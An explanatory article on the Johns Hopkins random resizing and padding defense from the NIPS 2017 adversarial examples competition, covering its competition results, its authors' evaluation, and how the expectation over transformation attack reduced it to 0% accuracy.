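# The Johns Hopkins randomization defense from the NIPS 2017 adversarial competition, and how it was broken

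## What did the NIPS 2017 competition test, and what did second place show?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, and people can fool them with adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the network return a wrong label. In 2017 Google Brain, a research group at Google, ran a public competition on making and resisting adversarial examples as part of NIPS, a large annual machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. A team led from Johns Hopkins University took second place among 107 defenses with an entry that resized each picture at random and padded it with zeros before classifying it. In February 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy of a classifier with this protection to 0%. The two results are compatible because the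 attackers in the competition knew much less about the defense than the three researchers did.

### How an attacker changes a picture

A network learns by reducing a loss $J(x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label $y$ of a picture $x$. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is a list of slopes, one per weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, and changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss.

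To keep the change small, the attacker works within a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Image files usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so it is convenient to write ε as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, about 0.031, a stored value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the whole budget on every pixel in a single step:

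$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known network at the time, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store.

Such small changes can be enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights $w$. An attacker who adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit ε doesn't depend on the size of the picture, but the effect on the sum grows with $n$. A color picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the size used in the competition, has 268,203 input values. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions cancel on average.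 The attack depends on matching the perturbation to the network value by value, so there is some reason to hope that shifting or rescaling the picture might disrupt it.

FGSM uses the gradient once. Iterative attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

Here α is the step size, and the clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The variant usually called projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point inside the budget. Two other iterative attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, look for a very small change that alters the label. Any of these attacks can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as a success, or targeted, which is harder and requires the attacker to produce one chosen wrong label.

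All of this requires the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organizers' account of the contest, classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole model, while a black-box attacker does not but may be able to feed it inputs and observe the outputs. The weakest attacker cannot inspect or query the model and has to rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

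How well attacks transfer between networks depends a lot on the method. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured this at ε = 16/255. FGSM examples computed on Inception v3 fooled that network 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time. The iterative version fooled Inception v3 every time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. They attribute the weaker transfer to the many greedy steps, which fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the one network. Carrying earlier gradients into each new step raised the success rate on Inception v4 to 48.8% with no loss on Inception v3. They won both attack tracks of the competition with this method, applied to several networks at once.

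### The rules of the competition

Researchers who propose a defense usually choose the attacks to try on it, so the defense may still fail against an attack they did not foresee. Kurakin and colleagues wanted a better test, so they opened three tracks (untargeted attack, targeted attack and defense) and ran every attack against every defense. The contest began in July 2017, with final submissions due on October 1. The last round drew 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

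Contestants submitted programs, and the organizers ran them. Contestants had 1,000 pictures for development. The final round used 5,000 new photographs that the organizers kept secret, with labels from ImageNet, the standard collection for this kind of work. The programs received the pictures in batches of 100 and had 500 seconds for each batch. For each batch, the organizers drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and gave the attack programs the value. They then forced any altered picture that exceeded this budget back inside it, and passed all the altered pictures to every defense.

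An attack program therefore produced its images once, without seeing how any defense responded. Under the rules, at least, these were black-box attacks without queries.

A defense earned a point for each altered picture that it labeled correctly. Its score was the share of possible points:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{p_1(d) + p_2(d) + \cdots + p_M(d)}{M}$$

In this formula, $M$ is the number of attacks that counted, and $p_i(d)$ is the fraction of the 5,000 pictures that defense $d$ still labeled correctly after attack $i$ had altered them. The score is an average over attacks that gives weak and strong attacks equal weight.

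The published results imply that 145 attacks counted toward the defenses' scores. The second-placed team had a raw score of 669,555 correct labels and a normalized score of 0.923524. Dividing the first by the second gives 725,000, or 145 attacks on 5,000 pictures each. The figures for the winner and the baseline give the same total. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), the second-placed team's own paper, reports an evaluation against 156 attacks, which is the total number of entries in the two attack tracks. The lower figure fits the rule that an attack did not count if it crashed or ran out of time on some pictures. The difference does not affect the ranking, since every defense had the same divisor.

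### The baseline that everyone could download

The organizers entered some defenses as baselines. The best one came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017). Most of the final entries, including the one from Johns Hopkins, built on that defense.

Adversarial training means adding adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. On datasets as large as ImageNet, researchers had used single-step attacks to limit the computation needed. Tramèr and colleagues found that an Inception v3 network trained this way misclassified 26.6% of single-step adversarial examples computed from its own gradient, but 36.3% of those computed on Inception v4, so a single-step attacker did better without the network's weights than with them. Training had made the loss curve so sharply around each image that the gradient no longer reliably indicated which changes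 were harmful, though other methods could still find them.

Ensemble adversarial training addresses this by taking some of the adversarial examples from other, already trained networks, whose gradients the new network cannot affect. For a larger network, Inception-ResNet-v2, it cut the error rate under the worst of a set of transferred attacks from 34.5% with ordinary adversarial training to 27.0%. The same network's error rate on clean pictures was 20.2%. Tramèr and colleagues say that the method gave no real protection against white-box iterative attacks.

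In the first development round, in August, this model came first of 70 entries with a score of 95.3%. Its creators then released it publicly, so any contestant could download the weights and compute gradients on them. The strongest contestants did. Dong and colleagues designed their untargeted attack to fool eight networks, including the released model. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, did something similar and reports an 87.4% success rate against it at ε = 16/255, compared with 58% to 63% against two related models held back for testing. In the final round the baseline scored 0.773 and ranked 56th.

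### Second place

The team "iyswim" consisted of Cihang Xie, Zhishuai Zhang and Alan Yuille of Johns Hopkins, Jianyu Wang of Baidu Research USA and Zhou Ren of Snap. They put random resizing and padding in front of the released baseline without changing its weights. The score rose from 0.773 to 0.924, or about 109,000 more correct labels out of 725,000. The entry also averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each picture, some of them flipped left to right, so the competition results don't show how much each part contributed to the gain.

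A team from Tsinghua University took first place with a score of 0.953. The team trained additional networks to remove the perturbation before classification, as Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) describe in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. After the contest, the organizers also computed a worst-case score for each defense, which was its lowest accuracy against any single attack.

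| Rank | Defense | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (Tsinghua) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim (Johns Hopkins, Baidu, Snap) | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Ensemble adversarially trained baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The defenses look much weaker in the second column of figures. At least one attack cut the winner's score to 11.8%, and at least one got about three quarters of the pictures past the Johns Hopkins entry. These figures are arguably the ones that matter for security, since a real attacker would use the best method available. The averages include 144 other attacks, many of them weak. Some were targeted attacks, which seldom succeeded even in their own track, where the best produced the chosen label 40% of the time.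 Preferred Networks, whose team came fourth among the untargeted attacks, reports that its attack ranked first when a participant re-ranked the entries with a method modeled on PageRank. The company takes this as a sign that its attack worked especially well against the leading defenses.

Even the worst-case column can overstate robustness, because it covers only submitted attacks. The defense with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, also used randomness. Tramèr and colleagues say it randomly perturbed each picture before passing it to the model they had released. Two entries therefore put randomness in front of the same network, and both scored much higher than the network alone, on average and in the worst case, which is decent evidence that randomness helped under these rules.

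During the contest, attackers had the weights of the network inside the Johns Hopkins entry but did not know that a random transformation was applied before it, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge in their contribution to the organizers' report. The jump from 0.773 to 0.924 therefore measures how often a perturbation fitted to a known network survives an unannounced change to the picture. Before its weights were released, the same baseline had scored 95.3% with no randomization. The comparison is rough, since the August round had different pictures and attacks, but it suggests that the random layers recovered much of what the baseline lost when its weights were published. The result is weak evidence of how well the defense would work against an attacker who knows that the layers exist and plans for them.

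Huang's untargeted attack already used part of such a plan. At each step, it applied small random distortions to the picture and averaged the resulting gradients, so that the perturbation would not depend on the exact placement of the pixels. Huang did this to improve transfer to unknown classifiers, not to beat random defenses in particular. The attack still had the highest worst-case score in its track, where it fooled each defense counted in that score on at least 34% of the pictures.

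The organizers of the following year's contest wrote in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) that the 2017 competition had shown ensemble adversarial training can defend effectively against attacks that rely on transfer. This conclusion fits the August round better than the final one, in which attackers had the baseline's weights and one attack cut the baseline's accuracy to 1.9%. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, the new rules let attackers query a model up to 1,000 times per picture and required every classifier's decision to be deterministic, which ruled out defenses that made fresh random choices each time they processed a picture.

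## How does random resizing and padding work, and how did its authors test it?

The competition tested the Johns Hopkins defense only against attackers who did not expect it. In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018, Xie and colleagues also tested it against attackers who knew about the random changes and prepared for one or several of them. How hard this is depends on how many different changes the defense can make.

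### The procedure

The defense adds two steps before an existing network without changing the network's weights. For a color picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the first step draws a whole number $s$ at random from 299 to 330 and resizes the picture to $s$ by $s$ pixels. The second step places the resized picture at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels and fills the rest of the frame with zeros. If there are $a$ columns of zeros on the left, there are $331 - s - a$ on the right, and the rows of zeros above and below also add up to $331 - s$. The network then classifies the whole frame. The defense draws a new size and position each time a picture is submitted, even if the picture is the same.

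One choice of size and position is a randomization pattern. A picture of size $s$ can start at any of $331 - s + 1$ columns and at any of as many rows, so Xie and colleagues count

$$\sum_{s=299}^{330} (331 - s + 1)^2 = 33^2 + 32^2 + \cdots + 2^2 = 12{,}528$$

patterns for a single picture.

These patterns are not equally likely, because the defense draws the size first and then the position. Size 299 allows 1,089 positions, while size 330 allows only 4. If all 32 sizes are equally likely, a given position at size 299 comes up once in 34,848 draws, and a given position at size 330 comes up once in 128. Half of all draws have a size of 315 or more, and those sizes account for only 1,784 of the 12,528 patterns, so the total somewhat overstates the variety an attacker faces.

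For the competition, the team narrowed the range of sizes to 310 through 330, which leaves 3,794 patterns by the same calculation. The program averaged its results over 30 versions of each image, each with a 50% chance of being flipped left to right. The team used the released Inception-ResNet-v2 baseline, which Tramèr and colleagues had trained by replacing half the images in each batch with single-step adversarial examples.

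Resizing and padding a picture once takes almost no computation, which Xie and colleagues list among the method's advantages. Running the network 30 times, as the competition entry did, takes much longer. Kurakin and colleagues reported a median of 126 seconds per 100 pictures for the entry, against 17 seconds for the baseline network alone, though this was still well within the 500-second limit.

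### Why it might work

Iterative attacks tend to overfit the network they are computed on, and Xie and colleagues suggest that the perturbations may also depend on the exact positions of the altered pixels. If so, resizing and shifting the image should disrupt the attack. The network should still recognize the image, since training on a dataset as large as ImageNet already lets it cope fairly well with changes of scale and position.

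Fixed resizing and padding would help only until attackers found out about it, because they could then compute the gradient through it. In this defense, the pattern is chosen at random after the attacker has finished, so even an attacker with the weights and the source code doesn't know which pattern to aim at.

The argument is weaker for single-step attacks, which transfer better, so Xie and colleagues leave those to adversarial training. Randomization in turn covers iterative attacks, where adversarial training is weaker. The random steps need no training, so anyone can put them in front of an existing adversarially trained network. The design is sensible, and the first half of the reasoning had some experimental support before the competition began.

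Evidence that image transformations can undo adversarial perturbations came from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). The researchers printed adversarial examples, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to Inception v3. At ε = 16/255, the network recovered the right label for 12.5% of the single-step examples, 40.4% of those from a basic iterative attack and 72.2% of those from an iterative attack aimed at the least likely label. These samples were small, about 100 pictures each, but digital tests on 1,000 pictures also found that blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of iterative examples. None of the attacks had taken the camera into account. Kurakin and his coauthors expected attackers to do better if they modeled the camera while computing the perturbation, and random resizing raises the same concern.

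### Test pictures and the cost on clean ones

Xie and colleagues tested the defense on four networks: Inception-v3, a 101-layer ResNet-v2, Inception-ResNet-v2, and an ensemble adversarially trained version of Inception-ResNet-v2. They picked 5,000 ImageNet images that all four classified correctly, so every network started at 100% accuracy. Because the random resizing and padding make results vary, they ran each defended network three times and averaged the results.

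On unaltered pictures, the random steps lowered accuracy to 97.3% for Inception-v3, 98.3% for ResNet-v2, 99.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2 and 99.2% for its adversarially trained version. These losses are small, but it is hard to say how large they would be in ordinary use, because the test set leaves out pictures that at least one network already got wrong. Those include both borderline cases that resizing might spoil and mistakes that it might correct.

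Shrinking the pictures also worked. Xie and colleagues resized them to between 267 and 298 pixels and padded them to 299, which gives the same number of patterns as enlarging. Accuracy was slightly lower under most attacks, which they attributed to the detail lost in shrinking.

### Three attackers with different amounts of preparation

The attacks were FGSM at ε = 2/255, 5/255 and 10/255, DeepFool, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The last two have no fixed budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a perturbation $r$ that minimizes

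$$\lVert r \rVert + c \cdot \max\left(Z_y(x+r) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x+r),\; -k\right)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, $y$ is the correct label, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Once a wrong label leads by $k$, the second term stops falling and only the size of the perturbation still counts. With $k$ near zero, the attack settles just past the boundary between two labels.

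In every test, the attacker computed adversarial examples on a target model with no randomness in it, and Xie and colleagues then ran those examples through the same network with newly drawn random resizing and padding. The three scenarios differed in the target model.

An attacker who ignores the random steps attacks the network alone, which is roughly what happened in the competition. In their slides on the method, Xie and colleagues still describe the competition as a white-box test, on the grounds that almost all the top attack teams had included the released network in their attacks.

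A single-pattern attacker knows about the resizing and padding layers and the range of sizes, and prepares the attack against the network with one fixed resizing and padding pattern. Xie and colleagues used the simplest pattern, which keeps the image at its original size and centers it in the frame with 16 pixels of zeros on every side.

In one test, the attacker tried to find a single perturbation that would fool the network under 21 patterns. The patterns combined five sizes (299, 307, 315, 323 and 331) with five positions (the four corners and the center), except that a picture of size 331 fills the frame and has only one position. The defense never draws size 331, so the attacker covered 20 of its 12,528 patterns. Xie and colleagues reduced this test to 500 pictures because it required so much computation.

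The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The first column of figures is for the network alone under direct attack, and the other three are for the network with random resizing and padding.

| Network and attack | No random steps | Attacker ignores them | Attacker uses 1 pattern | Attacker uses 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, FGSM at 10/255 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
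| Inception-v3, DeepFool | 0 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Inception-v3, Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |
| Adversarially trained, FGSM at 10/255 | 90.2 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 87.9 |
| Adversarially trained, DeepFool | 0.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 93.5 |
| Adversarially trained, Carlini-Wagner | 0.9 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 86.1 |

When the attacker ignored the random steps, Carlini-Wagner examples that always fooled Inception-v3 alone fooled the randomized version on about 3% of images. For the adversarially trained network, adversarial training accounted for nearly all of the accuracy under FGSM, while the random steps accounted for nearly all of it under the iterative attacks. Attackers who prepared for one specific pattern of resizing and padding did almost no better than those who ignored the random steps.

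An attacker who prepared for 21 patterns, less than 0.2% of the total, did much better. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled randomized Inception-v3 on 37.1% of pictures, up from 2.6%. Under the 21-pattern version of FGSM, randomization no longer helped Inception-v3. It classified 32.8% of pictures correctly, about the same as without randomization under ordinary FGSM. ResNet-v2 did worse, at 21.7%.

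FGSM perturbations that worked on the attacker's own 21 patterns generally worked on other patterns too. At ε = 10/255, Inception-v3's accuracy was 30.4% on the 21 patterns, 2.4 points lower than on fresh random draws. The gap was never more than 5.7 points across all four networks and all three values of ε. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations for Inception-v3 did fit the chosen patterns closely, with accuracy of 0.6% on those patterns and 62.9% on fresh draws.

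Xie and colleagues interpreted the 21-pattern results as a success under a very strong attack. They put the most weight on the adversarially trained network, which kept an impressive 86.1% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner, compared with 0.9% without the random steps. Its FGSM figures are less trustworthy because, without the random steps, accuracy rises with the attack budget, from 84.4% at 2/255 to 87.4% at 5/255 and 90.2% at 10/255. An attacker with a larger budget can always make the smaller change, so worst-case accuracy cannot rise. FGSM was evidently missing perturbations that would have worked.

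Xie and colleagues also tested averaging over 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 patterns per picture on the adversarially trained network. Averaging helped slightly on clean pictures and against attackers who had prepared for at most one pattern. In the 21-pattern test, it raised accuracy under the iterative attacks but barely changed it under FGSM. This fits the small gaps above. Averaging helps when an unlucky draw causes the mistake, but does little against a perturbation that works under most draws.

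### How much depends on alignment?

To separate the effects of resizing and padding, Xie and colleagues ran two smaller tests on the same 500 pictures, which they first enlarged to 330 by 330. In the padding test, they padded each picture to 331 by 331, which left four possible positions. The attacker prepared for three of them, and the defense used the fourth. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 70.2% for Inception-v3 and 98.2% for the adversarially trained network. FGSM at ε = 10/255 lost much less of its effect at the fourth position. Inception-v3's accuracy there was 38.8%, close to the 34.5% on the three positions the attacker had prepared for.

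The resizing test enlarged the images by one pixel, from 330 to 331, which made most of the adversarial examples from iterative attacks fail. Inception-v3's accuracy recovered to 97.8% under Carlini-Wagner, and even under FGSM at ε = 10/255 it rose from 36.4% to 51.0%.

Neither test was random, and an attacker who knew the last position or the new size could have targeted it directly. The tests measure how poorly a perturbation carries over from one alignment to another, and on that point they support the reasoning behind the defense.

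For comparison, Xie and colleagues replaced resizing and padding with random changes of brightness, saturation, hue or contrast, over the same ranges used to train the networks. These changes leave every pixel in place. The results for Inception-v3, with an attacker who ignores the defense, were as follows.

| Random change | FGSM at 2/255 | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 0% | 0% |
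| Brightness | 34.9% | 79.4% | 34.5% |
| Saturation | 34.2% | 82.6% | 39.2% |
| Contrast | 37.0% | 90.4% | 56.8% |
| Hue | 38.1% | 95.0% | 72.1% |
| Resizing and padding | 65.1% | 98.3% | 96.9% |

Resizing and padding did best in every column. The FGSM column is good evidence that alignment matters, because the color changes barely helped there. The DeepFool result is harder to attribute to alignment, because a random shift in hue restored 95.0% accuracy without moving any pixels.

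This is probably because DeepFool stops as soon as the picture crosses the boundary, so almost any disturbance can push it back. The camera study by Kurakin and colleagues is consistent with this. Their basic iterative attack took enough steps to be able to reach the edge of a 16/255 budget, and changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of its examples. The comparison is loose, since the two groups may have varied brightness by different amounts. Still, Xie and colleagues tested no iterative attack that uses a whole fixed budget, such as PGD. The very high accuracy in their tests is probably due partly to attacks that stopped at the first success, whereas an attacker who expects a disturbance has good reason to push further.

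Adding a color change to resizing and padding usually raised accuracy a little more. For example, adding a hue change raised accuracy under FGSM at 2/255 from 65.1% to 69.0%. According to the slides, small random noise, filtering and JPEG compression also added little.

### Why the tests stopped at 21 patterns

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest attack would consider every pattern the defense can produce. They did not run it because they considered it "computationally impossible". They argued that fooling so many patterns at once would take extremely long and "may not even converge". Xie and colleagues also cite their experiments, in Kurakin and colleagues' report on the competition, as evidence that attackers who know about the layers still cannot break the defense completely in practice.

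The worry about time is that computing a gradient for each of the 12,528 patterns at every step takes about 600 times as much work as using 21, and using 21 had already forced a smaller test. The worry about convergence is that no single small perturbation may fool the network under all the patterns, or that the search may fail to find one. Their FGSM results already gave some reason to doubt the second worry, because perturbations computed on 21 patterns worked nearly as well on the rest. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), concluded that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted its fixed set of patterns, which made it too weak a test of the defense.

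## How did expectation over transformation break the defense?

When Xie and colleagues ruled out an attack on all 12,528 patterns, a method for such attacks had been public for about four months. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) had developed the method, expectation over transformation (EOT), for a different problem and posted a first version of their paper, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, in July 2017. EOT optimizes the average result of an attack over random transformations and estimates that average by sampling. The defense paper does not cite it.

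### Objects that fool a classifier from every side

Ordinary adversarial examples tend to stop working when photographed from a new angle or in different light. Athalye and colleagues treated these changes as random transformations and looked for pictures that would each fool Inception-v3 under nearly all of them. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, picked a wrong label at random for each, and allowed random rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. They tested each adversarial picture under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the network gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time.

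The method also worked on solid objects when the attacker changed their surface colors. In simulations with ten objects and 20 target labels for each, the average success rate was 83.4%. The group then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. Inception-v3 labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

The Johns Hopkins defense rescales and shifts the picture. Athalye and colleagues did not hold their changes to the turtle to a fixed ε, so their result did not show whether the defense would fail. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The defense uses a narrow range of sizes and positions, so there was good reason to try the attack on it.

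### Averaging gradients over random patterns

Let $t$ stand for one randomization pattern and $t(x')$ for the altered picture $x'$ after resizing and padding. An attacker who wants the wrong label $y'$ looks for the picture that makes this label as likely as possible on average:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log P(y' \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{with every pixel of } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x$$

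Here $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over all patterns, each weighted by its probability $p_t$. To improve $x'$ step by step, the attacker needs the gradient of this average. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so

$$\nabla_{x'} \sum_t p_t \log P(y' \mid t(x')) = \sum_t p_t \, \nabla_{x'} \log P(y' \mid t(x'))$$

The right-hand side is also an average, and the attacker can estimate it by drawing $m$ patterns at random:

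$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_{x'} \log P(y' \mid t_i(x'))$$

Each term is easy to compute because the gradient can pass back through both resizing and padding. Every pixel of a resized picture is a weighted sum of original pixels, and padding only adds zeros around them. The attacker moves the picture slightly in the direction of the estimate, brings it back within the budget if necessary, draws $m$ new patterns and repeats.

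Averaging over several patterns makes the attacker less likely to change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose raising one pixel by one unit raises the attacker's objective by 2 under 70% of the patterns and lowers it by 1 under the other 30%. The average slope is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. An attacker who draws only one pattern has a 30% chance of getting a slope of −1 and lowering the pixel, which is a mistake for most patterns. With ten draws, the average is negative only if at least seven come from the 30% group, which happens about 1% of the time. Drawing new patterns at each step also lets later steps correct earlier mistakes, and later research found that this can make averaging within a step unnecessary.

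The accuracy of the estimate depends on $m$ and on how much the slopes differ between patterns, not on the total number of patterns. Similarly, a poll's margin of error depends on how many people are asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. For another randomized defense, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that ten samples per step gave useful gradients, which is less than half the work per step of the 21-pattern attack. Sampling also gives each pattern the right weight automatically, because the attacker can draw patterns with the defense's own code. The attacker therefore doesn't need the exact average, which Xie and colleagues correctly said would take enormous effort to compute at every step.

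### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT as part of a broader argument. They define obfuscated gradients as gradients that a defense's design makes useless to an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist. They distinguish three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the defense rounds pixel values, and rounding has no useful slope.
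- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, typically because the defense passes the picture through a very long chain of computations.

Random resizing and padding produces stochastic gradients. The gradient for any one pattern is correct, but the defense will probably use a different pattern.

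The paper also lists signs that a defense may be making adversarial examples hard for the test attacks to find. Single-step attacks may do better than iterative ones, or attacks computed on other models may do better than white-box attacks. An attack with no limit on the perturbation may still fail on some pictures, or allowing larger perturbations may not help the attacker. Random search may also find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.

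The first sign of a problem was in the defense's own 21-pattern test. Even single-step FGSM at ε = 2/255, which left randomized Inception-v3 with 41.2% accuracy, was more effective than the iterative DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks. Normally, an iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one.

However, FGSM is not directly comparable with the two iterative attacks, because it uses its whole perturbation budget while they search for the smallest change that works. The same caveat applies to the iterative attacks' failure on so many pictures despite having no fixed budget.

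In the competition, at least one attacker who did not know about the random layers cut the full entry's accuracy to 25.2%. In Xie and colleagues' own tests, informed attackers never got the adversarially trained version below 86.1%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the pictures, budgets and attacks differed. But attackers who know more should do at least as well, so a gap this large suggests that the 21-pattern attacks were weak.

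### The attack on the random layers

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first posted their results on February 1, 2018, about three months before Xie and colleagues presented the defense at ICLR. They put the random layers in front of Inception-v3 and ran a targeted EOT attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.031, or 8/255. The attack succeeded on every image, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

An attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong under all ten randomly drawn patterns. A perturbation that worked under 90% of patterns would pass this test only about 35% of the time. The perturbations must therefore have worked under nearly every pattern, which means the search did converge.

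The paper compares the 0.0% accuracy with the 32.8% from the defense's original evaluation, which used FGSM at 10/255. The new attack therefore lowered accuracy much further with a smaller perturbation budget. But the two tests also used different images and different kinds of attack, so the 32.8-point drop can't be attributed to sampling alone.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, by Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), provides a cleaner comparison. On 1,000 random ImageNet pictures at ε = 2/255, the 21-pattern attack left the randomized classifier with 36% accuracy, while an attack that sampled new patterns as it ran left about 1%. Both attacks used the same ε, so most of the difference probably comes from sampling. The team also reduced the accuracy of the competition's winning defense from 75% to 0% at that ε by computing the gradient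 through the denoiser as well as the classifier.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attributed the failure of the 21-pattern attack to overfitting, and Uesato and colleagues suggested the same explanation. An attacker who uses the same patterns at every step can exploit exactly how the pixels line up in those patterns. With new patterns at every step, a change that helps under only one of them is rarely reinforced, so the changes that build up are those that help under most patterns.

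This explanation fits the Carlini-Wagner perturbations, which worked far better on the attacker's own patterns than on new ones. It fits the FGSM perturbations less well, since they worked almost as well on new patterns but often failed even on the patterns used to compute them. They more likely failed because a single step is too little optimization. An iterative EOT attack avoids both problems.

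Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, including this one. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training.

### Does the result extend to the competition entry?

The 0.0% figure is for random resizing and padding in front of an ordinary Inception-v3. Neither Athalye, Carlini and Wagner nor Uesato and colleagues report a white-box attack on the full competition entry, which used an adversarially trained network and averaged over 30 patterns.

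The averaging would probably not have helped much. A perturbation that fools the defense in nearly every draw will also fool it after averaging over 30 draws, and the attacker can include flips among the sampled transformations. The adversarially trained network is the more serious complication.

In the slides presenting their paper at ICML in July 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that they attacked the parts of some defenses separately and usually did not try adding adversarial training. They reply that combining weak defenses usually produces another weak defense, unless there is an argument that the parts cover each other's weaknesses. Xie and colleagues had made such an argument, but it relied on randomization to stop iterative attacks, and EOT undermines that protection. Adversarial training could not make up for this, because the network from Tramèr and colleagues also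 gave no real protection against white-box iterative attacks.

In *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, Zhang and Liang (2019) ran ten steps of PGD on 1,000 pictures from the competition, averaging 100 gradients per step when the defense was random. They also tested their own defense, RandMix, which adds noise to each pixel and then pulls its color toward one of a few common colors in the picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. Both networks are versions of Inception-ResNet-v2.

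| Network and defense | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary network, random resizing and padding | 30.7 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 18.4 | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary network, RandMix | 60.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |
| Adversarially trained network, RandMix | 62.9 | 54.2 | 39.5 |

At 4/255, random resizing and padding gave the ordinary network no benefit, and the adversarially trained network was almost as weak on its own, so the two together would be unlikely to hold up well. But a combination can do better than either of its parts, as RandMix did with the adversarially trained network. Zhang and Liang did not run the white-box attack on the combination that Xie and colleagues had entered, so its accuracy under a full EOT attack can only be inferred.

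Other attacks on the full entry came close to this test. One was Sangxia Huang's, which placed second in the competition. It averaged gradients over random distortions, which is essentially EOT, and applied this to several networks at once, including the one inside the Johns Hopkins entry. Huang, who was apparently unaware of the July paper, wrote in the report by Kurakin and colleagues that no earlier work seemed to have described the idea explicitly for image classifiers. Zhang and Liang later ran the three top-ranked attacks against the full entry at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 57.3% under the winning attack, 28.3% under Huang's and 63.9% under the third-placed one.

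Huang left the random distortions out of the targeted attack because they severely reduced its success, even against networks whose weights were known. The classifiers usually still gave a wrong label, but not the one Huang had chosen. This seems to conflict with the 100% targeted success that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported. The results probably differ because Huang had only five seconds per picture and had to fool several networks, while the other three attacked one network with no time limit.

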